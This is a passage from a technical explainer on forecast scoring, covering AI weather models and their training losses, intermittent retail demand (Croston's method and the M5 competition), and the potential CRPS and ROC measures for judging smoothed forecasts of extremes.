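Like the generative radar models, several newer global models generate an ensemble, or set, of possible futures. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, as a diffusion model that uses each weather map it generates to produce the map for 12 hours later. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) report in *GenCast* that the model produces a 15-day ensemble in eight minutes and was more skillful than the leading physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 measures.

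GenCast's maps are sharp even though, as Subich and colleagues note, diffusion models like it learn to remove noise by minimising squared error. At each step, the network takes a partly noisy map as input and predicts the average of the clean maps it could have come from. Early on, this average is blurry. As the noise clears, the map fixes the position of each front, so fewer clean maps are possible and their average becomes sharp.

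The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) took another approach by changing the loss to CRPS. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, describe a network that receives random noise along with the current weather. During training it makes two or four forecasts from the same starting weather, each with different noise. For $M$ forecasts $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and an outcome $y$, a version of the score called the fair CRPS is

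$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x_j-x_k|.$$

The first part of the loss is the average miss. The second subtracts a credit for differences between the forecasts, so spread lowers the loss only when the credit exceeds the extra miss. The table shows the expected values for two forecasts on a flagged day, which has a 40% chance of 20 mm.

| Two forecasts | Average miss | Credit for spread | Fair CRPS |
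|---|---|---|---|
| Both 8 mm (the mean) | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Both 0 mm (the median) | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Each 20 mm with a 40% chance, independently | 9.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Each 20 mm with a 70% chance, independently | 10.8 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

The score is best when the forecasts vary exactly as the weather does. The ordinary CRPS divides by $M^2$ instead of $M(M-1)$, which halves the credit for the difference between two forecasts. The chance of 20 mm in each forecast that gives the best score would then be 30% instead of 40%, and the ensemble would underestimate the risk. But under the fair version, if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the other can take any value without affecting the score. Lang and colleagues fix this by mixing 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one, which lowers the best-scoring chance in the example only from 40% to 39.7%.

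Individual AIFS-CRPS forecasts kept realistic detail ten days ahead, while ECMWF's earlier network, trained on squared error, lost it. At a grid spacing of about 30 km, AIFS-CRPS predicted rain better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about the first eight days and worse after that. Lang and colleagues think the later rain forecasts differed too little from one another. Forecasts of pressure patterns outside the tropics differed too much, probably because the changes made to their starting conditions suited the less accurate physics-based model.

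AIFS-CRPS also needs only one pass through the network for each time step, whereas a diffusion model needs many. ECMWF put it into daily operation as AIFS ENS on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the current version dates from 12 May 2026 and makes 51 forecasts four times a day, each covering 15 days. It replaces the earlier CRPS loss with a multi-scale loss. The same day, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of outside models, including GraphCast. ECMWF also runs a single-forecast model, and the version it introduced in August 2025 still used squared error (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) experimentally extends its machine-learning forecasts to six weeks.

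### Can the architecture also be at fault?

Many weather networks compress the map onto a coarser grid before doing most of their calculations. Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues (2026) argue in *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* that this damages fine detail, in addition to the smoothing caused by squared error. Their model, Mosaic, first processes the map at full resolution. To limit computation, it lets each block of neighbouring points exchange information only with nearby points and a few relevant blocks elsewhere. Its training loss is the fair CRPS, computed on two forecasts at a time.

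They compared the power of forecast winds with that of real winds one day ahead, at the shortest waves the grid can represent.

| Model | Share of the real power |
|---|---|
| Stormer (single forecast) | 0.24 |
| ArchesWeather-Mx4 (single forecast) | 0.47 |
| Mosaic | 0.97 |
| Mosaic with early compression | 1.02 |
| Mosaic predicting the change since the last map | 1.00 |

In their introduction, Zhdanov and colleagues give compression as a second reason why networks lack fine detail, but in this test compression added power. They attribute the excess to aliasing, the effect that makes a wheel seem to turn backwards on film. Waves too short for the coarse grid reappear as false waves of another length. The paper's evidence therefore supports the claim that compression reduces accuracy, but not that it adds smoothing.

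They also found false detail when the network predicted only the change since the last map, because old features can remain where the predicted change doesn't cancel them. Lang and colleagues had met a similar problem in early versions of AIFS-CRPS, where smooth pressure lines became wiggly after many steps. They solved this by blurring the previous map before adding the change to it.

Judged by power ratios alone, the two faulty versions would look at least as good as Mosaic. Zhdanov and colleagues identified the fault from how the ratio rose towards the shortest waves. Forecast errors show the faults more clearly. In smaller training runs, early compression raised the error of six-hour forecasts by 3.9%. Replacing CRPS with squared error raised it by 0.9%, even though the error was measured as the RMSE of the average forecast, which squared error targets directly.

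Mosaic's cells are about 166 km wide, too coarse to show the core of a hurricane. The average of its ensemble had a ten-day RMSE for geopotential of 610, compared with 748 for GraphCast's single forecast. GraphCast was trained only on forecasts up to three days ahead, so its ten-day map is blurred but is not the best available average. An ensemble can provide that average as well as sharp individual maps, and the share of its forecasts that place a storm over a port estimates the chance of a hit.

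## Shop sales with many zero days

A shop ordering stock for the coming month often needs a forecast of average sales, even though a forecast of average rain is of little use to a flood office. Many products, from spare parts to slow-selling groceries, go days or weeks without a sale, which forecasters call intermittent demand. In a widely used classification from 2005, Syntetos, Boylan and Croston called a series intermittent if sales were more than 1.32 periods apart on average, or "lumpy" if the size of each sale also varied a lot.

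Suppose a shop sells no lamps on 80% of days, one on 10% and two on 10%. It sells 0.3 lamps a day on average. This average is the best forecast under squared error, even though actual daily sales are always a whole number and the median is 0.

### Daily forecasts and monthly orders

The mean of a total is the sum of the separate means, even if sales on one day affect sales on the next. The expected total for 30 days is therefore 30 × 0.3 = 9 lamps. Medians and other quantiles generally don't add up this way, as the table shows for independent days.

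| Statistic | For one day | Sum of 30 daily values | For the monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | 9 | 9 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 95% quantile | 2 | 60 | 15 |

A manager who adds up the daily medians will order no lamps for a month in which the shop will probably sell about nine. Absolute error would be a reasonable loss for a model that forecasts monthly totals directly, because the median monthly total is 9. It causes a problem here because the model forecasts single days and the manager adds up the results.

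For single-day sales, always forecasting 0 has a mean absolute error of 0.30, against 0.48 for always forecasting the mean of 0.3. The mean has the lower mean squared error, 0.41 against 0.50. If a team switches from squared to absolute error because its model's forecasts are low and flat, the model will therefore learn to forecast 0 every day. Even if a promotion doubled the chance of a sale to 40%, the median would stay at 0, so a model that had learned the effect perfectly would still forecast 0. Rounding forecasts to the nearest whole lamp causes the same problem, because 0.3 becomes 0.

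Like Gneiting, Kolassa argued in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020) that forecasters have to match the number they report to the score. Kolassa's later commentary, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), applies this to retailers, who want forecasts for single shops to add up to the forecast for a region. In its example, two products have the same skewed sales distribution, with a mean of 2 and a median of about 1.68, so the medians add up to 3.36. The median of their combined sales is 3.67 if they sell independently, 3.42 if their sales tend to rise together and 3.83 if one tends to rise when the other falls. The mean of the combined sales is 4 in all three cases, so squared error, which the mean minimizes, suits forecasts that have to add up.

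### Croston's two averages

Simple exponential smoothing moves a forecast part of the way towards each new value. With intermittent demand, the forecast jumps after a sale and then sinks through the zeros, so it is highest just after a sale, which is often when a shop reorders. J. D. Croston proposed a remedy in *Operational Research Quarterly* in 1972. The method keeps one running average of the size of a sale, $z$, and another of the gap between sales, $g$, and updates them only when a sale happens. If the latest sale was $y$ units and came $d$ days after the one before, then

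$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,(y - z), \qquad g \leftarrow g + \alpha\,(d - g), \qquad \text{forecast} = \frac{z}{g}.$$

The constant $\alpha$, often around 0.1, sets how quickly the averages respond. A lamp sale averages 1.5 units and comes every 5 days, so the forecast should be 1.5 / 5 = 0.3 units a day. This combines how often sales happen with how large they are to get the mean, as the hurdle models do for rain.

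The forecast is slightly too high on average because it divides by an uncertain gap. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimated gap for the lamps is typically about one day off the true 5. If it is 4 days half the time and 6 days the other half, the forecasts are 0.375 and 0.25, which average 0.3125 instead of 0.3. Syntetos and Boylan's correction multiplies the forecast by $1 - \alpha/2$, here 0.95, which lowers the average to 0.297. That is slightly too low, but the error falls from 4% to 1%.

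Neither version updates its forecast while nothing sells, so a discontinued lamp would keep its forecast of 0.3 indefinitely. A later variant by Teunter, Syntetos and Babai avoids this by updating its estimate of the chance of a sale every day.

### Forecasting Walmart's sales

The M5 Accuracy competition of 2020 tested such methods against machine learning. In it, 5,507 teams forecast daily sales at ten Walmart stores for 28 days (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). The stores sold 3,049 products, giving 30,490 product-store series. Including their totals by product, department, store and state, there were 42,840 series.

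*Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (Theodorou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a paper written with the organisers, classifies 73% of the product-store series as intermittent and another 17% as lumpy. The organisers' papers classify the series this way but give no overall share of zeros. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023) reports that about 60% of daily values are zero, counting from each product's first sale.

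The organisers chose a score based on squared error because absolute error would have favoured forecasts close to zero, and they wanted forecasts of average sales. For $n$ days of history and $h = 28$ forecast days, the root mean squared scaled error is

$$\mathrm{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}.$$

The denominator is the average squared change between consecutive days, so products with large and small sales get comparable scores. For the lamps, forecasting the mean would score about 0.71 and forecasting zero about 0.78. Taking the square root separately for each 28-day window lowers the best forecast slightly, to about 0.28 lamps a day, for the same reason as in Hunt's training batches. The final ranking gave equal weight to each of 12 levels, from single products in single stores up to total sales, and more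 weight to series with higher recent sales in dollars.

Three of the top five entries used a Tweedie loss, which targets the mean and assumes sales vary more where the mean is higher. The winner, YeonJun Im, averaged six models for each series, all built with LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The third-placed team used a modified Tweedie loss with 43 neural networks, and the fourth used a Tweedie loss with LightGBM. The fifth-placed entry used a Poisson loss, which is the Tweedie loss with a power of 1. These losses suit the score well, but the entries also differed in their inputs and models, so the ranking can't show how much the loss contributed.

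The winner's advantage over Croston's method was large for totals and small for single products.

| Level | Number of series | Croston's method | Winner | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 1 | 0.900 | 0.199 | 78% |
| Each store | 10 | 0.923 | 0.400 | 57% |
| Each product, all stores | 3,049 | 1.083 | 0.966 | 11% |
| Each product in each store | 30,490 | 0.926 | 0.884 | 4.5% |

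Makridakis and colleagues attribute much of the gap to seasonal patterns and information such as prices and holidays, which Croston's method ignores. Accounting for these can improve the predicted means enough to matter greatly for totals, while barely reducing the error for a single product. Suppose every product sells 20% more on Saturdays. Forecasting 0.3 lamps instead of 0.36 then adds only 0.0036 to the lamps' Saturday MSE, less than 1%, because most of that error comes from random variation in sales. But if every product's forecast is too low by the same proportion, the forecast for the store's Saturday total is also a sixth too low.

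Kolassa (2021) reports in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* that only 7.5% of teams did better than a simple benchmark, which forecast each product with exponential smoothing and added up the forecasts. The winner had a lower MSE than this benchmark on 58.5% of the series, but the runner-up did on only 6.7%. Kolassa links the runner-up's low figure to its whole-number forecasts. It still came second overall because its totals were excellent, presumably since rounding up and rounding down largely cancelled out.

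### Deciding how much stock to hold

The mean is right for expected sales but a poor target for stock. If the shop starts each month with 9 lamps, it will run short in about 42% of months. If it starts with 15, it will run short in about 4%, but more lamps will go unsold.

Pinball loss describes this choice directly. If losing a sale costs four times as much as having a lamp left over, the shop's expected cost is lowest at the 80% quantile of monthly sales, which is 12 lamps. If lost sales cost more, the best quantile is higher. Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues note in *Product sales probabilistic forecasting* that setting safety stock requires the upper part of the sales distribution. The shop must forecast that distribution for the whole period between deliveries, because adding up 30 daily 95% quantiles would give 60 lamps.

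*The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) describes a parallel competition in which teams had to forecast such distributions by giving nine quantiles for each of the same 42,840 series. The levels were 0.5%, 2.5%, 16.5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 83.5%, 97.5% and 99.5%, and the score was a scaled and weighted pinball loss.

Simple methods again did well for single products. Kolassa used only the quantiles of each product's past sales, taken separately for each day of the week, and scored 0.310 at the product-store level, which was competitive with the top 50 entries. A fitted distribution designed for counts with extra zeros scored 0.312. A Poisson distribution scored 0.360, probably because its variance must equal its mean, and retail sales usually vary more than that. The simple quantiles were much less competitive for higher-level totals.

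Better quantile forecasts may also change fewer orders than their scores suggest. Kolassa found that, of 929 products at a European retailer, shops could order only 168 as single units, while 381 came in cartons of 12. If the lamps came in cartons of 12 and the shelf was empty, a target of 9 or 12 would lead to an order of one carton, and a target of 15 would lead to an order of two.

### General-purpose models on intermittent demand

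On intermittent demand, the scores of general-purpose forecasting models such as Chronos depend heavily on which number users take as the forecast. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested five of these models on simulated demand. One was TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026. It outputs nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and uses the median as its single-number forecast. In the simulation, each period had a 30% chance of a sale, and sales averaged five units. The models forecast 12 periods ahead from histories of four lengths, ranging from 24 to 200 periods, with 200 series for each length.

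The table gives the range over those lengths. MASE is the mean absolute error divided by the average absolute change between periods, so it is the absolute-error counterpart of RMSSE. Bias is on the same scale as MASE, and a negative bias means the forecasts were too low.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
| Mean of past sales | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 | −0.07 to −0.02 |
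| Croston with the Syntetos–Boylan correction | 0.921–1.025 | 0.694–0.763 | −0.04 to 0.05 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its nine quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 | −0.06 to −0.01 |

TimesFM-3's median had lower absolute error than Croston's method and its variants at every length, but forecasting zero for everything did even better. The ranking reversed on squared error. A shop that ordered stock based on TimesFM-3's median would keep running out, because that forecast missed most of the demand. The other four models, including Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, behaved similarly, with a bias of −0.54 or lower.

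Averaging TimesFM-3's nine quantiles removed almost all the bias and brought the model's RMSSE level with that of the best Croston-type method. The network didn't need retraining, because its upper quantiles already contained the information about average demand that the median left out.

TimesFM-3 still did slightly worse at every length than quantiles taken directly from past sales, with a pinball loss of 0.288 to 0.325 against 0.282 to 0.314. This is roughly expected, because sales in the simulation were independent from one period to the next. Past sales held no useful information beyond their overall distribution, so a flat forecast was correct. The test can't show whether these models would detect a weekly pattern or the start of a promotion in real demand.

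Evidence from real spare-parts demand is harder to find. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) points out that the public benchmarks now used to rank general-purpose models contain little spare-parts data, so a model that ranks high overall may not forecast well for a parts warehouse. In *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?*, Kislinskii and Hameed (2026) found that specialised methods were the most accurate single models and that gradient boosting, the technique behind LightGBM, tended to do worse on its own. Combining a machine-learning model with a specialised method improved accuracy by up to 10%.

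## How much information a smoothed forecast still holds

A forecast can fail every heavy-rain test and still separate wet days from dry ones. In the flagged-days example, the squared-error forecasts of 8 mm and 0.5 mm are below the flood office's 10 mm alarm level, so the hit rate and the CSI are zero. Yet 80% of wet days have the 8 mm forecast, compared with 13% of dry days.

### Ranking wet days above dry ones

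A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers every possible alarm level at once. It plots the share of wet days with an alarm against the share of dry days with one. Above 8 mm, the alarm never sounds and both shares are zero. Between 0.5 and 8 mm, it sounds on flagged days, which include 8 of the 10 wet days in every 100 and 12 of the 90 dry ones, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.133. At lower levels it sounds every day and both are 1. Straight lines join these three points, and the area under them is

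$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.133)(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.867)(0.8+1) = 0.053 + 0.780 = 0.833.$$

Like the AUC for the French rain stations, this is the chance that a random wet day ranks above a random dry one, here with ties counted as half. The wet day is flagged and the dry day is not with probability 0.8 × 0.867 = 0.693. The two forecasts tie with probability 0.28, and half of that adds 0.14.

A constant forecast has an area under the ROC curve of 0.5, the same as guessing. Doubling every forecast, or stretching the forecasts to match the spread of real rain, leaves the area at 0.833 because the order of the days stays the same. But the area is calculated for a single yes/no event and doesn't account for how much rain falls. Scoring the amounts as well requires turning each forecast into a distribution first.

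### Isotonic distributional regression on five days

*Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, the method suggested earlier for the West Bengal forecasts, does this with isotonic distributional regression. It assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of exceeding any given amount of rain. The table shows the method applied to five past days, sorted by forecast.

| Day | Forecast (mm) | Rain (mm) | Over 0 mm? | Fitted chance | Over 5 mm? | Fitted chance |
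|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| B | 2 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| D | 5 | 20 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| E | 7 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 50% |

The method takes one rainfall amount at a time and marks each day 1 if the rain exceeded that amount and 0 if not. The marks should never fall going down the table. For 0 mm, they fall from day B to day C, so the method replaces both with their average, 50%. If that average were lower than the value for day A, the method would add A to the group too, and continue merging until no value was lower than the one above it. For 5 mm, the marks fall from day D to day E, so those two days get 50% each.

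Together, the fitted chances give each day a distribution of possible rainfall. Days D and E each have a 50% chance of 5 mm and a 50% chance of 20 mm, although no forecast was above 7 mm. For a new forecast of 4 mm, halfway between the forecasts for C and D, the method averages the two days' chances, giving a 75% chance of any rain and a 25% chance of more than 5 mm.

These chances are coarse when groups are small, since a group of two days can only give 0%, 50% or 100%. In *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026) checked where new outcomes fell within the fitted distributions. The percentiles clustered at simple fractions such as one half and one third instead of spreading evenly. Smoothing the distributions removed the clusters but introduced other calibration errors.

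The method also works on real rainfall, as *EasyUQ* showed by fitting it to daily forecasts for Frankfurt airport from 2007 to 2014 and testing it on 2015 and 2016. The forecasts came from HRES, the single high-resolution forecast that ECMWF makes with its physics-based model. The table gives the paper's continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS) in millimetres.

| Forecast | One day ahead | Five days ahead |
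|---|---|---|
| HRES as a single number | 1.125 | 1.686 |
| HRES converted to a distribution | 0.732 | 1.001 |
| ECMWF's 51-member ensemble | 0.752 | 0.981 |
| Average for the week of the year, converted to a distribution | 1.242 | 1.242 |

A single forecast value, combined with a record of past errors, did about as well as an ensemble of 51 model runs. This comparison slightly overstates the method's skill, because the ensemble predicts averages over grid cells and nobody had corrected it for conditions at the airport.

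### The potential CRPS

Gneiting and colleagues use the same conversion to measure the information in a forecast. They fit the distributions to the test cases themselves, then calculate the average CRPS and call it the potential CRPS. For a forecast distribution $F$ and outcome $y$, where $F(z)$ is the forecast chance of at most $z$ millimetres, the score is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\right)^2dz.$$

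The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is therefore the squared error of the forecast probability that rain is at most $z$, as in the Brier score, added up over all values of $z$.

In the five-day example, day A scores zero. Days B and C are wrong by 50 percentage points between 0 and 5 mm, so they each score 0.5² × 5 = 1.25 mm. Days D and E are wrong by 50 percentage points between 5 and 20 mm, so they each score 0.5² × 15 = 3.75 mm. The average over the five days is 2.0 mm. A forecast that gives all five days the same distribution, with each observed amount at its actual frequency, averages 3.6 mm. The skill is the relative improvement over that forecast, 44%.

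Only the order of the forecasts affects the fit, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the potential CRPS unchanged. The potential CRPS is zero only if higher forecasts were always followed by equal or heavier rain and equal forecasts were always followed by equal rain.

Gneiting and colleagues showed this in the simulation described earlier, in which a known weather state determines the distribution of outcomes. They scored the raw state as a fourth forecast, alongside the mean, median and 90% quantile.

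| Forecast | RMSE | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Weather state itself | 10.00 | 3.52 |
| Conditional mean | 7.58 | 3.52 |
| Conditional median | 7.75 | 3.52 |
| Conditional 90% quantile | 12.46 | 3.52 |

They then used the same four forecasts to predict the square of the outcome. The 90% quantile now had the best RMSE because it was the largest, and the potential CRPS was again identical for all four.

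In the flagged-days example, the potential CRPS is 1.35 mm for the network trained on squared error and 1.80 mm for a constant forecast. The network's smoothed forecast therefore has a skill of 25%, even though its CSI at 10 mm is zero.

### AI models against ECMWF's physical model

WeatherBench 2 is a public collection of global forecasts and the data needed to check them. Gneiting and colleagues used its 2020 forecasts to compare HRES with GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, another AI model. All three started from ECMWF's analyses and were scored against them. GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS for pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but not on temperature.

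In this comparison, the version of GraphCast that starts from ECMWF analyses was trained on data from 2016 to 2021, including the test year, 2020, as Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. The standard version, which starts from the ERA5 reanalysis, had no training data from 2020. It also beat HRES on pressure and wind, whichever dataset was used as the truth. For temperature, the ranking depended on the dataset.

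The potential CRPS also reflects what a forecaster could achieve. For HRES, it closely tracked the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, though it was somewhat too optimistic one day ahead and too pessimistic seven and ten days ahead.

Biegert and colleagues extended the method to extremes with a weighted version that counts the squared difference only above a threshold. With a threshold of 10 mm in the five-day example, only days D and E contribute. Each adds 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 mm, so the average over the five days is 1.0 mm. Dry days stay in the calculation, so forecasting a high chance of heavy rain still worsens the score when none falls.

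The extended comparison included FuXi and daily rainfall, and used about 20 million forecasts for each model, variable and lead time. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable and lead time on monthly records, meaning values beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and calendar month since 1979. The test period had 14,417 rainfall records, about one in 1,400 cases, spread over 27% of grid points. GraphCast scored best on these at every lead time, well ahead of HRES at short lead times and slightly ahead at longer ones. For rain above the 99th percentile, GraphCast and FuXi scored about the same. Pangu-Weather does not forecast rain.

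The evidence is more limited than the figure of 20 million suggests. Grid points with any rainfall records had fewer than two on average, and one storm can set records at many points. Biegert and colleagues also tested the differences between models at each grid point for values above the 99th percentile. In about 97% of all combinations of place, variable and lead time, no single model was significantly better than all the others. Next-day rain in the tropics was one of the clearest exceptions, with GraphCast often significantly better than every other model.

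The rainfall ranking also depends on ERA5 alone, because the ECMWF analyses used in the second comparison contain no daily rain. GraphCast, unlike HRES, learned to reproduce ERA5's rain. Refitting the amounts removes differences in how heavy the rain is, but not in where and when it falls in ERA5.

### Scoring only the days with an extreme

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published two months earlier. They collected 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020, and left out rain because of biases in ERA5. For these records, HRES had a lower RMSE than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost all lead times. The AI forecasts fell further short when records were broken by larger margins, which Zhang and colleagues took as a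 sign that the models cannot extrapolate beyond their training data.

Scoring forecasts only on cases selected by their outcomes favours forecasts that lean towards the extreme. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The flagged-days example shows how strong the effect can be.

| Forecast | MSE, all days | MSE, wet days only | Potential CRPS (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean (8 or 0.5 mm) | 27 | 191 | 1.35 |
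| Stretched (14 or −1 mm) | 36 | 117 | 1.35 |
| Random draw (20 mm or nothing, at the true chance) | 54 | 270 | 1.69 |
| 20 mm every day | 360 | 0 | 1.80 |

A forecast of 20 mm every day is perfect on wet days but useless as a warning, because it doesn't distinguish them from dry days. On wet days, the stretched forecast looks much better than the conditional mean, although both contain the same information.

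Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average would fall further short of larger record values, because the largest outcomes tend to be those where the unpredictable part was also large. If forecast and outcome follow a joint bell curve with correlation $\rho$, the best-scaled forecast falls short by an average of $1-\rho^2$ times the outcome's distance from its mean. At a correlation of 0.9, the average shortfall is 1.9 degrees on a day 10 degrees above average and 2.85 degrees on a day 15 degrees above. The shortfall grows linearly even when there is no limit on what the model can predict.

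*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) adds that HRES is one physical simulation rather than an average, so its extremes aren't muted. That can't be the whole explanation, because a random draw in the table varies as much as real rain and still does worse than the mean on wet days. It often puts the rain on the wrong day. The paper found that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of heat records. A random member of that ensemble would be above the average only about half the time, so HRES either ran hotter or contained more information.

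Running hotter partly explains the result for heat. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested HRES and three AI models, including Aurora, on records over land in 2022. Zhongwei Zhang, the second author, also led the earlier study. All four models started from the same analyses, and none of the AI models was trained on data from that year. The counts below are per 100 records that occurred, calculated from the paper's miss rates and false alarm ratios.

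| Model | Heat records caught | False heat alarms | Wind records caught | False wind alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 4 | 14 |

HRES forecast heat records 1.5 times as often as they occurred. It forecast about the right number of wind records, while the AI models forecast far too few. HRES generally had the lowest squared error on record cases alone, but it ranked last at longer lead times on a version of squared error that keeps all cases and concentrates on values beyond the record. That version penalizes a forecast 1 degree above the record when the outcome is 1 degree below three times as heavily as the reverse.

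The paper also splits this second score into three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{discrimination} + \text{miscalibration}.$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecast that always gives the average outcome. Discrimination is how much the forecast would improve on that score after the best order-preserving correction, and miscalibration is the error added by not making that correction. With ordinary squared error, the stretched flagged-days forecast gives 36 − 9 + 9 = 36, and the conditional mean gives 36 − 9 + 0 = 27. The weather models had similar discrimination, though Pangu-Weather's was somewhat lower. Most of the difference between HRES and the AI models came from miscalibration. On the weighted potential CRPS, HRES still did well at short lead times but no longer beat the AI models consistently.

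Some of the evidence for HRES does not depend on selecting extreme days. Zhang and colleagues also raised and lowered each model's forecasts by multiples of their standard deviation, and compared the share of records caught with the share of warnings that were correct. This comparison counts false alarms, and HRES still did better than the AI models. It also did better on the much smaller set of cases in which both it and GraphCast had forecast a record. Zhang and colleagues applied the same adjustment everywhere, whereas the potential CRPS allows a separate curve at each grid point. With so few records at each point, fitting separate curves may hide real differences between models. The question is still open for single forecasts of records.

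Ensembles avoid much of the problem because they all forecast a distribution. For record heat three days ahead, Wessel and colleagues found that the AI ensembles WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had Brier scores 24% and 21% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Statistically correcting the physical ensemble improved its score by only 14%. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on records in 2022. When checked against ERA5, the AI ensembles beat the physical ensemble on heat and cold at almost every lead time and size of record, but their advantage on wind shrank for larger records and longer lead times. Neither study covers rain, where zero values make averaging most severe.

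### Where the potential score misleads

The potential CRPS fits its distributions to the same cases that it scores, so its skill against a constant distribution can never be negative. If the forecasts rank the days in exactly the wrong order, the method merges all the days into one group and the skill is zero. Random forecasts therefore have positive skill on average. For $n$ independent days with no tied forecasts, that average is

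$$\frac{\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n}{n-1}.$$

This is 50% for two days and just under 1% for 702, the number of forecasts at each grid point in the June study. The real figure is probably higher because weather persists from one day to the next.

Testing on new data removes this advantage. In the June study, Biegert and colleagues also fitted the distributions to 2018 and 2019 and applied them to 2020, for HRES and Pangu-Weather. The ranking of the two models stayed largely the same, but the scores got worse, rising to about six times as high for extreme pressure one day ahead. A flood office could use the method to warn of heavy rain, but not of record rain. The distributions contain only amounts that have already occurred, so the method gives every new record a chance of zero, whichever model made the forecast.

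Combining places with different climates creates the kind of false skill Hamill and Juras described. Suppose 20 mm of rain falls on 18% of days at one station and 2% at another, and a forecaster knows only these two frequencies. Pooling the stations gives an ROC area of 0.72 and a skill of 7% in potential CRPS. At either station alone, the area is 0.5 and the skill is zero. Gneiting and colleagues avoid this by fitting each grid point separately, but seasons can have the same effect. When Biegert and colleagues compared FuXi with a seasonal average instead of a constant distribution, FuXi's skill on extremes ten days ahead was negative at many grid points.

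The flood office also needs more than a good ranking to issue a warning. It has to know, for example, that a forecast of 8 mm means a 40% chance of 20 mm. Estimating that chance requires a record of past forecasts from the same model, and an update to the model can make that record obsolete. Location errors are a further problem for rain. If the model puts each storm one grid cell too far east, a fit at single grid points may show little information in output that a forecaster would find very useful.

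No correction can separate days that have the same forecast, such as a day certain to get 8 mm of rain and a day with a 40% chance of 20 mm and otherwise no rain. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the fitted distribution gives both a 20% chance of 20 mm. The network's internal representation may distinguish them, but that information is lost in its single output.

### Checks for a forecast that never reaches the alarm

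When a network's forecast is low and flat, its output may be constant, it may be compressed but still rank cases correctly, or it may lack useful information that is present inside the network. Checking for these possibilities from easiest to hardest avoids unnecessary retraining. The checks are most useful after training is finished, because GraphCast's training curves showed that fading early in training can be temporary.

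The first thing to check is the spread of the predictions at each place in each season, at full numerical precision. Predictions between 0.0002 and 0.0009 mm look constant on a graph but may still rank every day correctly. If the predictions are identical, the ROC area is 0.5 and no adjustment to the output can help. Identical predictions can have several causes, including training on absolute error when most observed values are zero, a dead layer in the network, and inputs that hold no information.

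If the predictions vary, their order can be tested by calculating the ROC area for several rainfall thresholds, separately by place and season. A second test fits EasyUQ to earlier years, scores it on later ones and compares it with the usual distribution for the time of year. Shuffling the forecasts in blocks of several weeks, within the same season, shows how much skill chance can produce. If the real forecasts clearly do better than the shuffled ones, they are compressed but informative. A lower alarm threshold chosen on earlier data, or the EasyUQ probabilities, will then recover warnings without changing the network.

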